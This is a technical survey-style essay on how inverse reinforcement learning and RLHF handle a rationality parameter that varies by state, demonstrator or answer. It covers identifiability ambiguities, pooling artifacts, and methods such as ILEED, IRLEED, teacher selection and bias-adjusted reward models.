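If standard software for the entropy-maximising agent is modified by replacing its constant β with β(s), its entropy bonus will make it wrongly predict that people seek out the states where their choices are least rational. With a constant β, the same bonus caused only the mild preference for a train with two carriages.

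Real people probably foresee some of their lapses. A driver may expect to make more mistakes on ice but not after a bad night's sleep. The observer therefore needs an assumption about which lapses the person foresees, as well as one about β(s).

### A separate scale ambiguity in every state

With a constant β, doubling all the rewards and halving β changes no choice. With β(s), the observer can make a different adjustment in every state. Under the action formula, the log-odds of a over b in state s are

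β(s) · [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

Dividing β(s) by any positive function c(s) and multiplying all the value differences in state s by c(s) leaves their products unchanged, so every log-odds and every choice probability stays the same. The value of c(s) can be chosen independently in each state.

Suppose the driver's log-odds of avoiding a scrape are 8 on a dry road and 1 on the ice. Her β may be an eighth as large on the ice, with the same amount at stake. Or her β may be the same and a scrape on the ice may matter an eighth as much, perhaps because traffic is slow there and a slide only scuffs the bumper. Many combinations of a smaller drop in β and a smaller drop in the stakes also fit.

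The observer can still compare actions within a state, because a change of unit preserves the order of the actions and the ratios of their value differences. But the observer can't compare one state with another, and so can't tell whether the driver has more to lose on the ice or on the dry road, or on which she is more rational.

Each state has another free number. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that softmax choices depend only on differences between the values of actions, so adding the same amount to the value of every action in a state doesn't change the choice probabilities. Choices on the ice therefore don't show how good or bad it is to be there.

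### Why planning ahead does not settle it

It may seem that the driver's choice of route should resolve the ambiguity. The Bellman equation links states by setting the Q-value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by a factor γ:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)].

If sliding into the barrier on the bridge is very bad, the bridge should look worse from the junction.

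But the equation adds no restriction if the reward can be anything. The observer can choose any positive β(s) and divide the log-odds in each state by it to get the value differences between actions. The observer can also choose any overall value v(s) for each state, which fixes the Q-values. Then

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · E[v(s′)]

gives a reward that satisfies the Bellman equation and reproduces every choice. This works whether the person expects to act perfectly, foresees lapses or follows soft values, because each assumption changes only how v(s) follows from the Q-values.

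*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes all the rewards that fit a given policy for soft agents with a constant β. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the result more conveniently. If a policy gives every action a positive probability, exactly one reward fits it for each choice of v(s). This leaves one free number per state even when β is known, and an unknown β(s) adds a second.

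Suppose the driver takes the bridge 46% of the time and slides on 27% of her crossings. She may have β = 0.25 on the ice, value a scrape at −4 and foresee her slides. Or she may have β = 2 everywhere, value a scrape on the bridge at only −0.5, and dislike driving onto the bridge by 0.94 units. The dislike offsets the smaller penalty for a scrape, and she makes the same choices at both points in either case.

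The two drivers would respond differently if the council gritted the bridge so that it was as easy to drive on as a dry road. The clumsy driver would then take it 88% of the time, and the driver who dislikes bridges would still take it 46% of the time. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point that, when β is constant, rewards that fit equally well can predict different behaviour once the transition probabilities change.

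Economists encountered this problem in dynamic discrete choice models, which describe people who choose repeatedly and plan ahead. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that the free value in each state is essentially the only ambiguity when the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions. Both results assume that β is constant.

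A common remedy is to assume that the reward of one action is known in every state, such as that doing nothing is always worth 0. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this assumption "far from innocuous", and it isn't enough to identify β(s). Whatever β(s) the observer chooses, some v(s) gives that action its assumed reward in every state. The observer would need to know the rewards of at least two actions in each state, which is close to already knowing the stakes.

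### Assumptions that link the states

To compare β between states, the observer needs something that stays fixed while the state changes.

The simplest approach is to offer the same outcomes in different states. Helzner proves that if the observer knows what the options are worth, and at least two differ in value, the log-odds on a single menu determine β in each state. If the values are unknown but the same in both states, they cancel and leave the ratio of the two β values, as with the rested and tired groups. Comparing choices between hot and cold drinks in summer and winter would be misleading, because the weather changes what the drinks are worth. In a task with several steps, the outcomes must also lead to the same future.

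The observer can instead assume that rewards depend on a few features, with the same weights everywhere. Suppose the driver cares only about delay and scrapes. On dry roads, a minute's delay shifts her log-odds by 2 and a scrape shifts them by 8. On the ice, the shifts are 0.25 and 1. Both shifts are eight times smaller, so under this assumption her β is eight times lower on the ice. The assumption also rules out the driver who dislikes bridges, because the reward has no term for bridges. But if she cared proportionally less about everything on the ice, the data would look the same.

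One could also observe several people who share a reward. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) assume that an AI system learns from teachers who have the same utility function but different values of β. In one example, three professors with β of 0, 0.01 and 50 judge how relevant scientific papers are.

When β varies with state, comparing two drivers who have the same value differences on the ice gives only the ratio of their β(s) there. Dividing both drivers' β(s) by the same c(s) and multiplying the shared value differences by c(s) leaves their predicted choices unchanged, so the comparison can't reveal whether ice makes driving harder for everyone. To learn that, the observer needs a driver whose skill is known to be the same everywhere, or a further restriction on the rewards.

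Cao and colleagues also show that observing agents pursue the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine that reward up to a constant. For example, two commuters with the same reward might drive through a town, one before a new bridge opens and one after. The result assumes that rationality β is constant, so it doesn't directly cover β(s), which varies with state.

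The observer can also look for a variable that changes β but not the reward, as grit on the bridge might. If the driver's log-odds of holding her lane rise from 1 to 8 after gritting, and a scrape is as bad as before, her β on grit is eight times her β on ice. To compare the ice with the dry road, the observer must also assume that a gritted road is as easy as a dry one. The method is safest for the last choice in a sequence, because a change in β there can change the Q-values of earlier choices. At the junction, for example, a driver who foresees her slides will value the bridge more highly after gritting.

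### Lerner's weight vectors

Lerner combines two of these assumptions, a small set of features and several people with one reward. He describes each state by a list of features φ(s). One vector of weights, θ_R, turns the features into a cost, and another, θ_β, turns them into a rationality parameter. The cost of a state is θ_R · φ(s), its β is θ_β · φ(s), and a trajectory's probability is proportional to

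exp(−Σ [θ_β · φ(s)] · [θ_R · φ(s)]).

If one person provides all the data, the parameters are redundant, as Lerner notes, and the observer can't tell which vector represents reward and which represents suboptimality. Swapping θ_R and θ_β only changes the order of multiplication, so every trajectory keeps its probability.

Lerner used the values θ_R = (0, 1) and θ_β = (1, 100) in a simulation. If the two features are x and y, a state has cost y and rationality x + 100y, and their product is y · (x + 100y). Swapping the vectors makes the cost x + 100y and the rationality y, which leaves the product the same in every state. The data therefore can't show whether the person is indifferent to x, as in the original version, or dislikes it, as in the swapped one.

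A second person with the same costs and a rationality of 3x + y has the product y · (3x + y). If the data are rich enough to reveal both products, y must be the cost (up to its unit), because it is the only factor they share. A second person with a rationality of 2x + 200y wouldn't help, because the products would also share the factor x + 100y. The method therefore requires people who find different things difficult.

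Using separate features for cost and rationality would also prevent the swap, and Lerner suggests trying this in future work. The observer would then have to know beforehand which features affect each. Because β is a weighted sum, it can also be negative in some states unless the features and weights prevent this. The model would then predict that the person prefers higher-cost options in those states.

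The evidence for the model is a single figure. Lerner simulated trajectories in a gridworld with the two weight vectors above, and the figure shows that the method recovered them from a discrete set of candidates. He says this "works pretty well" but that he has not compiled rigorous results. Since the data can't distinguish the two vectors from the same vectors swapped, any preference for one assignment over the other must have come from the candidate set or the prior. The simulated agent also followed the model exactly, so recovering its parameters doesn't test whether people follow the model.

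Lerner planned several experiments but ran none of them. He intended to use existing data from 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with up to eight runs each, to test whether the learned rewards would produce good play and whether the model would predict people's actions better than a constant β. He also planned to infer people's goals in gridworlds from the first part of their route.

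Even with human data, the trajectory formula would treat a low β(s) as indifference. If every player often burns the soup, the model can fit this by reducing their penalty for burnt soup, whether or not they care about it.

### Varying the cost of information

Economists have recently studied variables that change β but not the reward. They use Matějka and McKay's model of rational inattention, in which the unit cost of information, λ, plays the role of 1/β. For example, a clearer description of an option should lower λ without changing the option's value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) gives linear inequalities that an observer can use to check first whether rational inattention fits a person's actions at all. The actions satisfy these inequalities if and only if they are consistent with maximising utility minus some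 cost of information.

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, derive a simple formula for λ. Suppose an option is worth 2 units more on one occasion than on another, the person could not see this without paying attention, and everything else is the same. The log-odds of choosing it over an alternative of fixed value then rise by 2/λ. If they rise by 1, λ is 2 and β is 0.5. The person's prior expectations also affect the log-odds, but equally on both occasions, so they cancel.

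The formula requires known payoffs. Kristensen and Zhu prove that, once the analyst fixes a zero and a unit, choices can determine both the uncertain part of the payoffs and λ at each value of the variables that affect it. The result holds even if people have mistaken expectations that the analyst doesn't know, but it requires at least three options, enough variation in the observed variables, and no unobserved differences between people.

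The analyst must also know which variables affect payoffs and which affect the cost of information. Kristensen and Zhu call this a strong assumption and know of no result that would let an analyst determine it from the data. This assumption resolves the state-by-state ambiguity, so an analyst who doesn't already know whether tiredness makes a person less attentive or less interested can't use the theorem to find out.

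In the main example of *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (Wang 2026), a worker sees the wage for an online task but doesn't know how well the task suits her until she thinks about it. The wage affects her payoff, and the clarity of the task's description affects only how hard it is to find out how well it suits her.

When information takes no effort to get, every worker learns whether the task suits her. The share of workers who accept then rises gradually with the wage, because the lowest wage they would accept differs from worker to worker. When information takes a lot of effort to get, workers learn less about how well the task suits them and rely more on the wage. Their decisions become more alike, so the share rises more steeply. If they learn nothing, they all accept above a certain wage and all refuse below it. A low β therefore weakens people's response to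 what they must find out, but it can strengthen their response to what they already know.

Wang uses the steepness to estimate λ. He treats the acceptance curve as a distribution of minimum wages, with variance V(x) for description x, and derives

δ² · V(x) + 2 · δ · λ(x) · C(x) = 1.

Here δ is the payoff from one unit of wage, C(x) is a covariance the analyst can compute from the curve, and the 1 is the variance of workers' suitability, which Wang uses as the unit. The analyst finds δ from the description with the widest spread of minimum wages, because information is free or nearly free there. The equation then gives λ(x) for every other description. This method requires that the cost of information get arbitrarily close to zero for some descriptions, and that suitability have the same distribution whatever the wage or description.

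He applied the method to 137 job postings on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for short tasks.

| What the description specifies | Estimated λ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task and workload | 0.0033 | 0 to 8 |
| Task only | 0.0164 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Workload only | 0.0079 | 0 to 2.11 |
| Neither | 0.0134 | 0 to 8 |

The lowest estimate is for the clearest descriptions, as expected, but the intervals are far too wide to rank the categories. The estimates also depend on the assumed distribution of suitability. With a less flexible distribution that other economists have used, the estimated cost was zero in all four categories, although it fitted the data less well. Wang's main contribution is the proof that the costs can be identified under his assumptions. His application doesn't yet show that clearer descriptions make people choose more consistently.

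### When β only appears to vary

An observer can also find a β(s) that varies between states even when nobody's rationality changes. This often happens when the data combine choices from different people.

Suppose half the people in a study have β = 5 and the other half choose at random, with β = 0. When two options differ by 1 unit, the consistent half almost always picks the better one, and the group picks it about 75% of the time. The log-odds are 1.08, so the fitted β is 1.08. When the options differ by 3 units, the group still picks the better one about 75% of the time, because the consistent half was already almost always right and the random half doesn't respond to the size of the difference. The log-odds are 1.10, and dividing by 3 gives a fitted β of 0.37.

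If each person's β is the same in a low-stakes state and a high-stakes state, a researcher who fits β(s) to the pooled data will wrongly conclude that people become much less rational when the stakes are high.

Lapses have the same effect within one person. Someone who chooses at random 10% of the time and otherwise has β = 5 has a fitted β of 2.82 at a difference of 1 and 0.98 at a difference of 3.

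The mix of people can also differ between states. If the half of drivers who choose at random stay at home when it snows, the fitted β at a reward difference of 1 rises from 1.08 on dry roads to 5 on ice, so ice appears to make drivers more rational. A person's experience can also differ between states. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, β stays constant while a person's estimates of the rewards gradually approach the truth. Someone who has driven mostly on dry roads would have worse estimates for ice, and an observer who assumed she knew the true rewards would mistake her inexperience for a lower β.

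The pooling problem arises because an average of softmax rules is generally not a softmax rule. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove that one softmax model can't always represent a mixture of people in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. For any three options, a single softmax model for comparisons implies

P(1 beats 2) · P(2 beats 3) · P(3 beats 1) = P(1 beats 3) · P(3 beats 2) · P(2 beats 1).

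Both sides have the same numerator, the product of the three options' weights, and the same denominator. In log-odds, the advantage of 1 over 2 plus the advantage of 2 over 3 must equal the advantage of 1 over 3.

A mixture can violate this equation. Shirali and colleagues give the example of two equally common types of people, one with rewards of 1, 2 and 3 for the options and the other with 1, 2 and 4. The left side is then 0.0478 and the right side 0.0491. Mixing different values of β can make the two sides differ much more, since a person with β = 5 behaves like a person with β = 1 and rewards five times as large. For our half-random group and options worth 2, 1 and 0, the left side is 0.139 and the right side 0.048.

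The proposition shows only that there are some mixtures a single model can't represent, although Freedman and colleagues describe it as if it applied to mixtures in general. If half the people have exactly the opposite preferences to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, and a single indifferent person would produce the same data. Passing the three-option test therefore doesn't prove that everyone has the same β. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes in general which sets of comparisons a single model can represent.

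Pooling can also make a change in β look like a change in preferences. One person with a positive β is more likely to choose the better option whatever the size of β, but the ranking learned from a group's pooled choices can depend on β. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, half the people value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The average values are 4.5, 5 and 4. With β = 1, direct preference optimization, a common method for training language models on comparisons, ranks the first answer above the second. If everyone's β falls to 0.5, it ranks the second above the first. If labellers were less consistent in the evening, a system trained on the evening data could rank a different answer first, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

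When most people in a group are indifferent, their choices can almost completely hide the strong preferences of the rest. One of the proofs by Shirali and colleagues multiplies everyone's rewards by a number γ and adds enough indifferent people to keep the average reward the same. Suppose everyone initially prefers one answer by 1 unit, so that 73% of choices favour it. With γ = 10, nine people in ten are indifferent and the tenth prefers the answer by 10 units. The average preference is still 1 unit, but only 55% of choices favour the answer. As γ grows, that share approaches 50%. The proof uses this to show that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

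Researchers can detect many of these problems if they know which choices came from the same person. In the half-random group, two choices by the same person at a difference of 3 are both correct 62.5% of the time. If everyone had β = 0.37, both would be correct only 56% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of estimators can't measure how much preferences vary between people, even with unlimited anonymous comparisons, but that pairs of answers from the same person allow an approximate estimate. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying hidden types of labeller requires rankings of three or more answers.

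Another check is to vary the stakes within a single state. If everyone there has the same β, the log-odds rise in proportion to the reward difference. In the half-random group, they level off at about 1.10 however large the stakes are. To test whether ice lowers β, a researcher should therefore follow the same drivers on both surfaces, with the same range of stakes on each.

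## Methods that learn a varying rationality parameter

Following the same drivers on ice and on dry roads takes a planned experiment. In most large datasets of human behaviour, many people contribute to different parts of a task, and nobody records how good they are at it. Researchers have proposed several ways to learn from such data how consistency varies. The methods differ in whether they let consistency depend on the demonstrator, the state or the individual answer.

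### Demonstrators with different skills

Imitation learning trains a machine to copy demonstrations, often without inferring a reward. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, treats every recorded action as correct, so it copies poor demonstrators' mistakes as well as good demonstrators' skill. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) presents ILEED, a method that tries to separate the mistakes from the skill. Besides the demonstrations, the only extra information it needs is who gave each one.

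ILEED describes each state by a short list of numbers f(s), which represent the skills the state calls for. It describes each demonstrator i by a list ωᵢ of the same length, which represents how good they are at each skill. Their expertise in a state depends on how well the two lists match:

ρ(s, i) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(s) · ωᵢ)).

Suppose the first number in each pair represents washing dishes and the second represents vacuuming. A demonstrator with skills (3, −3) has an expertise of 0.95 in a state that requires only washing dishes, (1, 0), and 0.05 in a state that requires only vacuuming, (0, 1).

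When there are n possible actions, the demonstrator takes action a with probability

ρ · π*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/n,

where π* is the optimal policy. Expertise is therefore the share of occasions on which the demonstrator follows the optimal policy instead of acting at random, which makes 1 − ρ a lapse rate.

If the optimal policy always takes the better of two actions in a state, expertise ρ gives log-odds of ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) for choosing that action, or 2.20 at ρ = 0.8. Under softmax, the same log-odds equal β times the reward difference between the actions. Low expertise in a state can therefore mean a low β or a small reward difference, and ILEED can't separate the two because it never estimates a reward.

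ILEED uses a neural network to represent the unknown optimal policy. It fits this network, the state descriptions and the demonstrators' skill levels together to maximise the likelihood of all the recorded actions. This can work without labels for the correct actions because competent people tend to agree with one another. But if most demonstrators make the same mistake, ILEED will learn it as the optimal action.

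Even perfect data can fit two explanations. Suppose Ann goes left in some state 95% of the time and Ben does so 50% of the time. The optimal policy may be always to go left, with Ann's expertise at 0.9 and Ben's at 0. Or it may be to go left 95% of the time, with Ann's expertise at 1. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can recover the true policy if it starts with the correct state descriptions and the states share skills in a suitable way, so that expertise in one state limits what it can be in others. In practice ILEED also has to learn the state descriptions, which the proof doesn't cover.

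In three of the paper's four experiments, ILEED assigned each demonstrator a single level of expertise for all states, because letting it vary with the state did not improve performance. The first of these used a gridworld with obstacles, where one simulated demonstrator out of ten acted well 99% of the time and the other nine acted almost at random. ILEED's policy earned an average reward of 0.91, compared with 0.18 for behavioural cloning. The second used recordings of six people guiding a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average over seven combinations of the data, compared with 61.6% for the best rival imitation method, although the two tied at 78.0% on the full data set. In the third, ILEED estimated the expertise of chess players in endgames. The estimates ranked five rating bands correctly, from 0.921 to 0.933, but the top two bands differed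 by only 0.0001.

State-dependence mattered in the fourth experiment, which combined three gridworld tasks into one. Each of the three simulated demonstrators was an expert in one task and acted well only some of the time in the other two.

| Chance of acting well outside one's speciality | Reward of best demonstrator | Reward of ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.86 |
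| 50% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.89 |

A version without state-dependence did poorly on this task. The advantage over the best demonstrator disappears when all the demonstrators are fairly good at everything. The simulated demonstrators also made mistakes in exactly the way the model assumes, and Beliaev and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the estimated expertise with the true expertise when it varies by state. The experiment is evidence that modelling expertise as state-dependent can produce a better policy, but it is still unclear whether the estimates measure anyone's skill.

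### Noisy demonstrators and mistaken ones

A demonstrator can also be very consistent and still wrong about what is worth doing. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) model this with IRLEED, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. The true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights θ. Demonstrator i acts on the weights θ + εᵢ, where εᵢ is their error, and chooses actions by softmax over soft Q-values with a rationality parameter βᵢ. Someone who always heads for the wrong corner of a grid has a high βᵢ and a large εᵢ, whereas someone who wanders has a low βᵢ. Both βᵢ and εᵢ are the same in every state, so IRLEED lacks the state-dependence of ILEED.

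ILEED isn't quite a special case of the new model, although the paper presents it as one. With three or more actions, mixing in random actions generally produces different probabilities from lowering β.

IRLEED updates βᵢ as in a calibration test, raising it when the demonstrator earned more reward than the model predicts. But it measures that reward with its current estimate of the demonstrator's own mistaken weights, and this estimate changes during the fitting.

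This is a problem because the demonstrator's choices depend only on the product βᵢ · (θ + εᵢ). Suppose the true weights θ are (2, 2) and this product is (1, 1) for Ben. He may have β = 0.5 and no errors, or β = 1 and undervalue both features by 1. Beliaev and Pedarsani note that the likelihood alone even allows a shared reward of zero, with individual errors explaining everything people do.

They therefore add a penalty for large errors, which favours the explanation that Ben is less consistent. But this penalty doesn't set the unit of reward, because halving all the weights and errors and doubling every β leaves the predictions unchanged and makes the penalty smaller.

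In gridworlds with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better on average than those of standard maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage was greatest when the demonstrators were consistent but mistaken, a pattern that a varying β alone can't describe. With noisy and mistaken demonstrators in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, IRLEED, without training in the simulator, scored 1.34 times as much as the best demonstrator, while ILEED scored 0.84 times as much. When every demonstrator was good, all the methods did about equally well.

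IRLEED's only human data came from two Atari games, where the researchers combined recordings of skilled people with a skilled program's play. IRLEED scored 17% more than the algorithm it builds on and 41% more than ILEED. The human recordings were made from web browser screenshots, and their colours and timing differed from those of the simulated games. A low β for the human players would therefore partly reflect recording quality, just as the drone's estimate of β fell when its model left out a coffee spill.

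Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers the true reward, and outside the gridworlds they measured only how well the learned policies performed.

### Which teacher to ask

When the data are comparisons, β can depend on who answers and on the question. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) give each teacher a β-function, which assigns a β to every pair of trajectories. Each teacher's β peaks at 1 at the centre of their speciality and falls off in a bell curve. Some pairs lie far from every teacher's speciality, such as those whose two trajectories belong to different specialists' areas.

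They tested this with four simulated teachers and an existing algorithm that learns from comparisons. In a task where a simulated figure walks, the algorithm scored 259 when a randomly chosen teacher answered each question and 890 when the teacher with the highest β did. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the score rose from 396 to 756, but it varied so much between the five runs that this gain is uncertain. The researchers also had the algorithm ask about pairs of similar trajectories, which are less likely to fall between specialities. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because questions about similar trajectories are less informative.

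The main limitation is that Daniels-Koch and Freedman chose the β-functions themselves and gave them to the algorithm. They propose learning the functions from the variation in a teacher's answers to similar questions, or training a neural network to predict expertise alongside the reward. Their early attempts suggested that this is difficult.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that a less consistent teacher can be more informative, because the frequency of mistakes reveals how much two options differ. Always asking the teacher with the highest β therefore isn't the best strategy either. The table gives the information a system can expect from one answer by a teacher with β = 1 and by one with β = 10, when two possibilities are equally likely.

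| What the system doesn't know | Teacher with β = 1 | Teacher with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a is better or worse than b by 1 unit | 0.16 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Whether a is better than b by 0.5 or 2 units | 0.067 bits | 0.003 bits |

A single answer from the careful teacher settles which option is better. After that, the system can predict that teacher's next answer with near certainty, so the other teacher's next answer is about 20 times as informative.

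Barnett and colleagues propose choosing the teacher whose next answer is expected to most reduce the error in the system's beliefs. They simulated a system that learns how much people value cleanliness, vegan food and spiciness in restaurants. The system could choose among 21 teachers, with β evenly spaced from 0 to 4, and asked 100 questions. This rule led to more accurate beliefs than always asking the most consistent teacher, choosing one at random, or always asking the teacher with β = 1. It mostly selected teachers with a high β at first, then teachers with a lower β as the system became surer which restaurants were better.

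The rule looks only one question ahead, and it requires a known, constant β for each teacher. Errors in those values would also greatly affect the later stage, because assuming twice the true β halves the inferred differences.

Freedman and colleagues offer a way to estimate the missing values. The observer asks every teacher about the same pair, many times, and calculates

β̂ = ln((1 − P)/P),

where P is the share of answers that favour the worse option. This is just the log-odds of choosing the better option, so, as with the rested and tired groups, it gives the ratios between the teachers' β values but not the values themselves. The observer does have to know which option is better, and the teachers must all agree on it. If one of them sincerely prefers the other option, the estimate for that teacher is negative.

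To test the procedure, the researchers simulated two teachers with β values of 0.01 and 1, and rescaled the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1. They report a mean squared error of 0.061 and call the procedure accurate. But the rescaling removes nearly all the error from the larger estimate, so almost all the remaining error must come from the teacher with β = 0.01, whose estimate is typically off by at least 0.25. The procedure is accurate enough to tell a careful teacher from a nearly random one, but not to measure how random the second one is.

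An example in the same paper shows how easy it is to overlook the unit of reward. In a simulated vaccine trial, the "teachers" are a symptom survey, an antigen test and a PCR test, with β values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54. A patient without symptoms has a utility of 8 and a patient with a fever has a utility of 0.5. With this difference of 7.5, a β of 2.54 means that the PCR test confuses the two about five times in a billion. If 2.54 is instead the log-odds of a correct result, the test is right 93% of the time, which is far more plausible. The published values seem to be log-odds that still need to be divided by the difference in utility.

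Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background. A system that relied on biased estimates might stop asking some groups of people.

### Lowering β for individual answers

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* goes further and gives each answer its own β. A language model reads the question, the two options and the person's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The rationality parameter is then

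β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))).

Here θ is a threshold on D, and k sets how sharply β falls as D passes it. In the larger of the paper's two experiments, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. An answer with D = 0.3 then gets a β of 0.95, and an answer with D = 0.5 gets 0.05, so β is almost a step function of D.

One of the biases is the conjunction fallacy. People read that Linda is a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination. Most say that she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible. The method nearly ignores a labeller's answer if it makes this mistake, but assigns a β close to 1 to the correct answer from a labeller with some training in statistics.

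The researchers used two sets of multiple-choice questions that psychologists and computer scientists had designed to trigger biases. BRU has 205 questions about eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The researchers paired the correct answer to each question with a biased one, then simulated labellers who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. They trained a reward model on these labels, and then trained a language model to maximise the learned reward.

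| | Correct answers, CogBias | Correct answers, BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | about 2% | 9–10% |
| Separate β for each answer | 67.6% | 49.2% |

The language model scored 42.4% on CogBias before this training. On BRU, it scored about 8 percentage points higher after training than before, but the gain was not significant with only 21 test questions.

A single question with three biased labels and one correct label shows why every fixed β fails. At β = 1, the reward model fits the labels best when it scores the biased answer ln 3, or 1.10, above the correct one. Any other fixed β changes the size of this gap, but the biased answer still scores higher. If β is instead 0.05 for each biased label and 0.95 for the correct one, the biased labels have a combined weight of only 0.15 against 0.95, and the best fit scores the correct answer about 2.5 higher.

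This also shows that the new β doesn't describe how people choose. In the softmax rule, a person has one β for each question, and the probabilities of the two possible answers add up to 1, but here β depends on the answer. With a gap of 2.5, a β of 0.95 gives the correct answer a probability of 0.91, and a β of 0.05 gives the biased answer a probability of 0.47, for a total of 1.38. The formula weights labels by how much the judge trusts them.

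The researchers also tried a β that depends only on whether the question is likely to trigger a bias. That version does describe a possible chooser, but it got only 9.4% of the BRU questions right, no better than a fixed β. This is expected, because a β that is the same for both answers can't overturn the majority.

So the information about which answer is correct must come from the judge. This fits the results for individual biases. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points on the 21 biases where the judge identified the biased answer more than 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point on the four where the judge was close to guessing. A comparison with a language model trained on the judge's verdicts alone would show whether the human labels added anything, but the paper's baselines used only fixed or random values of β.

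The method therefore imposes a standard of rationality more than it estimates how rational anyone is. This may be reasonable for the Linda question, where probability theory determines the right answer. It is harder to defend when a labeller prefers a cautious plan or an early reward, because a judge could mistake what the person wants for a bias. The researchers acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but reply that they reinterpret people's answers only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. But those experiments concern people in general, and whether a particular person made a mistake on a particular question is still the judge's opinion.

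### Difficult choices and drifting attention

A β that depends on the difficulty of a question avoids this problem, because it is the same whichever answer the person gives. Swait and Adamowicz (2001), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity, and Consumer Behavior*, measured the difficulty of a choice by the entropy of the choice set,

H = −Σ p · log p,

where p is the predicted probability of each option. A set with one obvious winner has an entropy near 0, two evenly matched options have 0.69, and ten evenly matched options have 2.30. The scale of the logit model, which plays the role of β, is then a function of H, and the analyst estimates that function together with people's tastes.

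Ordinary softmax already predicts that people will be inconsistent when options are close in value. A complexity effect makes them even less consistent than softmax predicts, because the options are hard to compare. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0, and β is 1 for the two close pairs but 2 for the easier pair, the best and the worst. The log-odds are 1 for each close pair and 4 for the easier pair. With a constant β, the log-odds for the easier pair would equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.

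Researchers can check this sum without knowing the rewards. Normally distributed noise also makes the log-odds exceed the sum, but by much less (3.8 compared with 3.3 if the noise has a standard deviation equal to the smaller difference). Lapses and pooled data have the opposite effect. Difficulty can also change how people decide, for instance by making them look only at the price. Their choices may then be perfectly consistent, so a lower β would misdescribe them.

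According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Singhal and colleagues (2024) adjusted the rationality parameter β based on predicted difficulty and signals such as clicks and the time a labeller spent.

In long laboratory tasks, attention may drift even though the questions stay equally hard. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic noise estimation*, model a participant who switches between two hidden states, following an ordinary choice model such as softmax when engaged and choosing at random in the other state, which amounts to β = 0. The method fits the probabilities of switching along with the other parameters. After each choice, it updates the probability that the participant is engaged, much as a robot's confidence filter does.

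Suppose an engaged participant chooses correctly 95% of the time, a disengaged one chooses correctly 50% of the time, and participants have a 5% chance of switching states between choices. If an observer is 90% sure that the participant is engaged and then sees a mistake, the observer's confidence falls to 47%. After a second mistake in a row, it falls to 8%. A model with a constant lapse rate would treat the two mistakes the same way whether they were consecutive or 50 questions apart. The two-state model attributes widely separated mistakes to slips by an engaged person, and a cluster of mistakes to a lapse of attention.

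Li and colleagues found in simulations that the two-state model fitted choices better and recovered the other parameters more accurately than a model with a constant noise level, especially when the simulated participants had long inattentive periods. They also applied the two-state model to four published data sets. The model can't show that a person's mind wandered, because someone who deliberately tries a new strategy for twenty questions also produces a cluster of apparent mistakes.

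### Short planning and forgetting

People can seem random to an observer who overestimates how far ahead they plan. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets planning depth vary with the state, whereas the methods above vary the amount of noise. It builds on evidence that people plan less deeply under time pressure and stop thinking through a course of action when they see a large loss in it.

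SC-AIRL learns one reward and several policies trained on it. Each policy adds up the reward over a different number of steps and uses its own learned estimate of the value of everything later. After training the policies, the researchers hold them fixed and fit a "router", a network that gives each policy a weight in each state. The router learns the weights that make a person's recorded actions most probable, and these weights are used to estimate how far ahead that person was planning.

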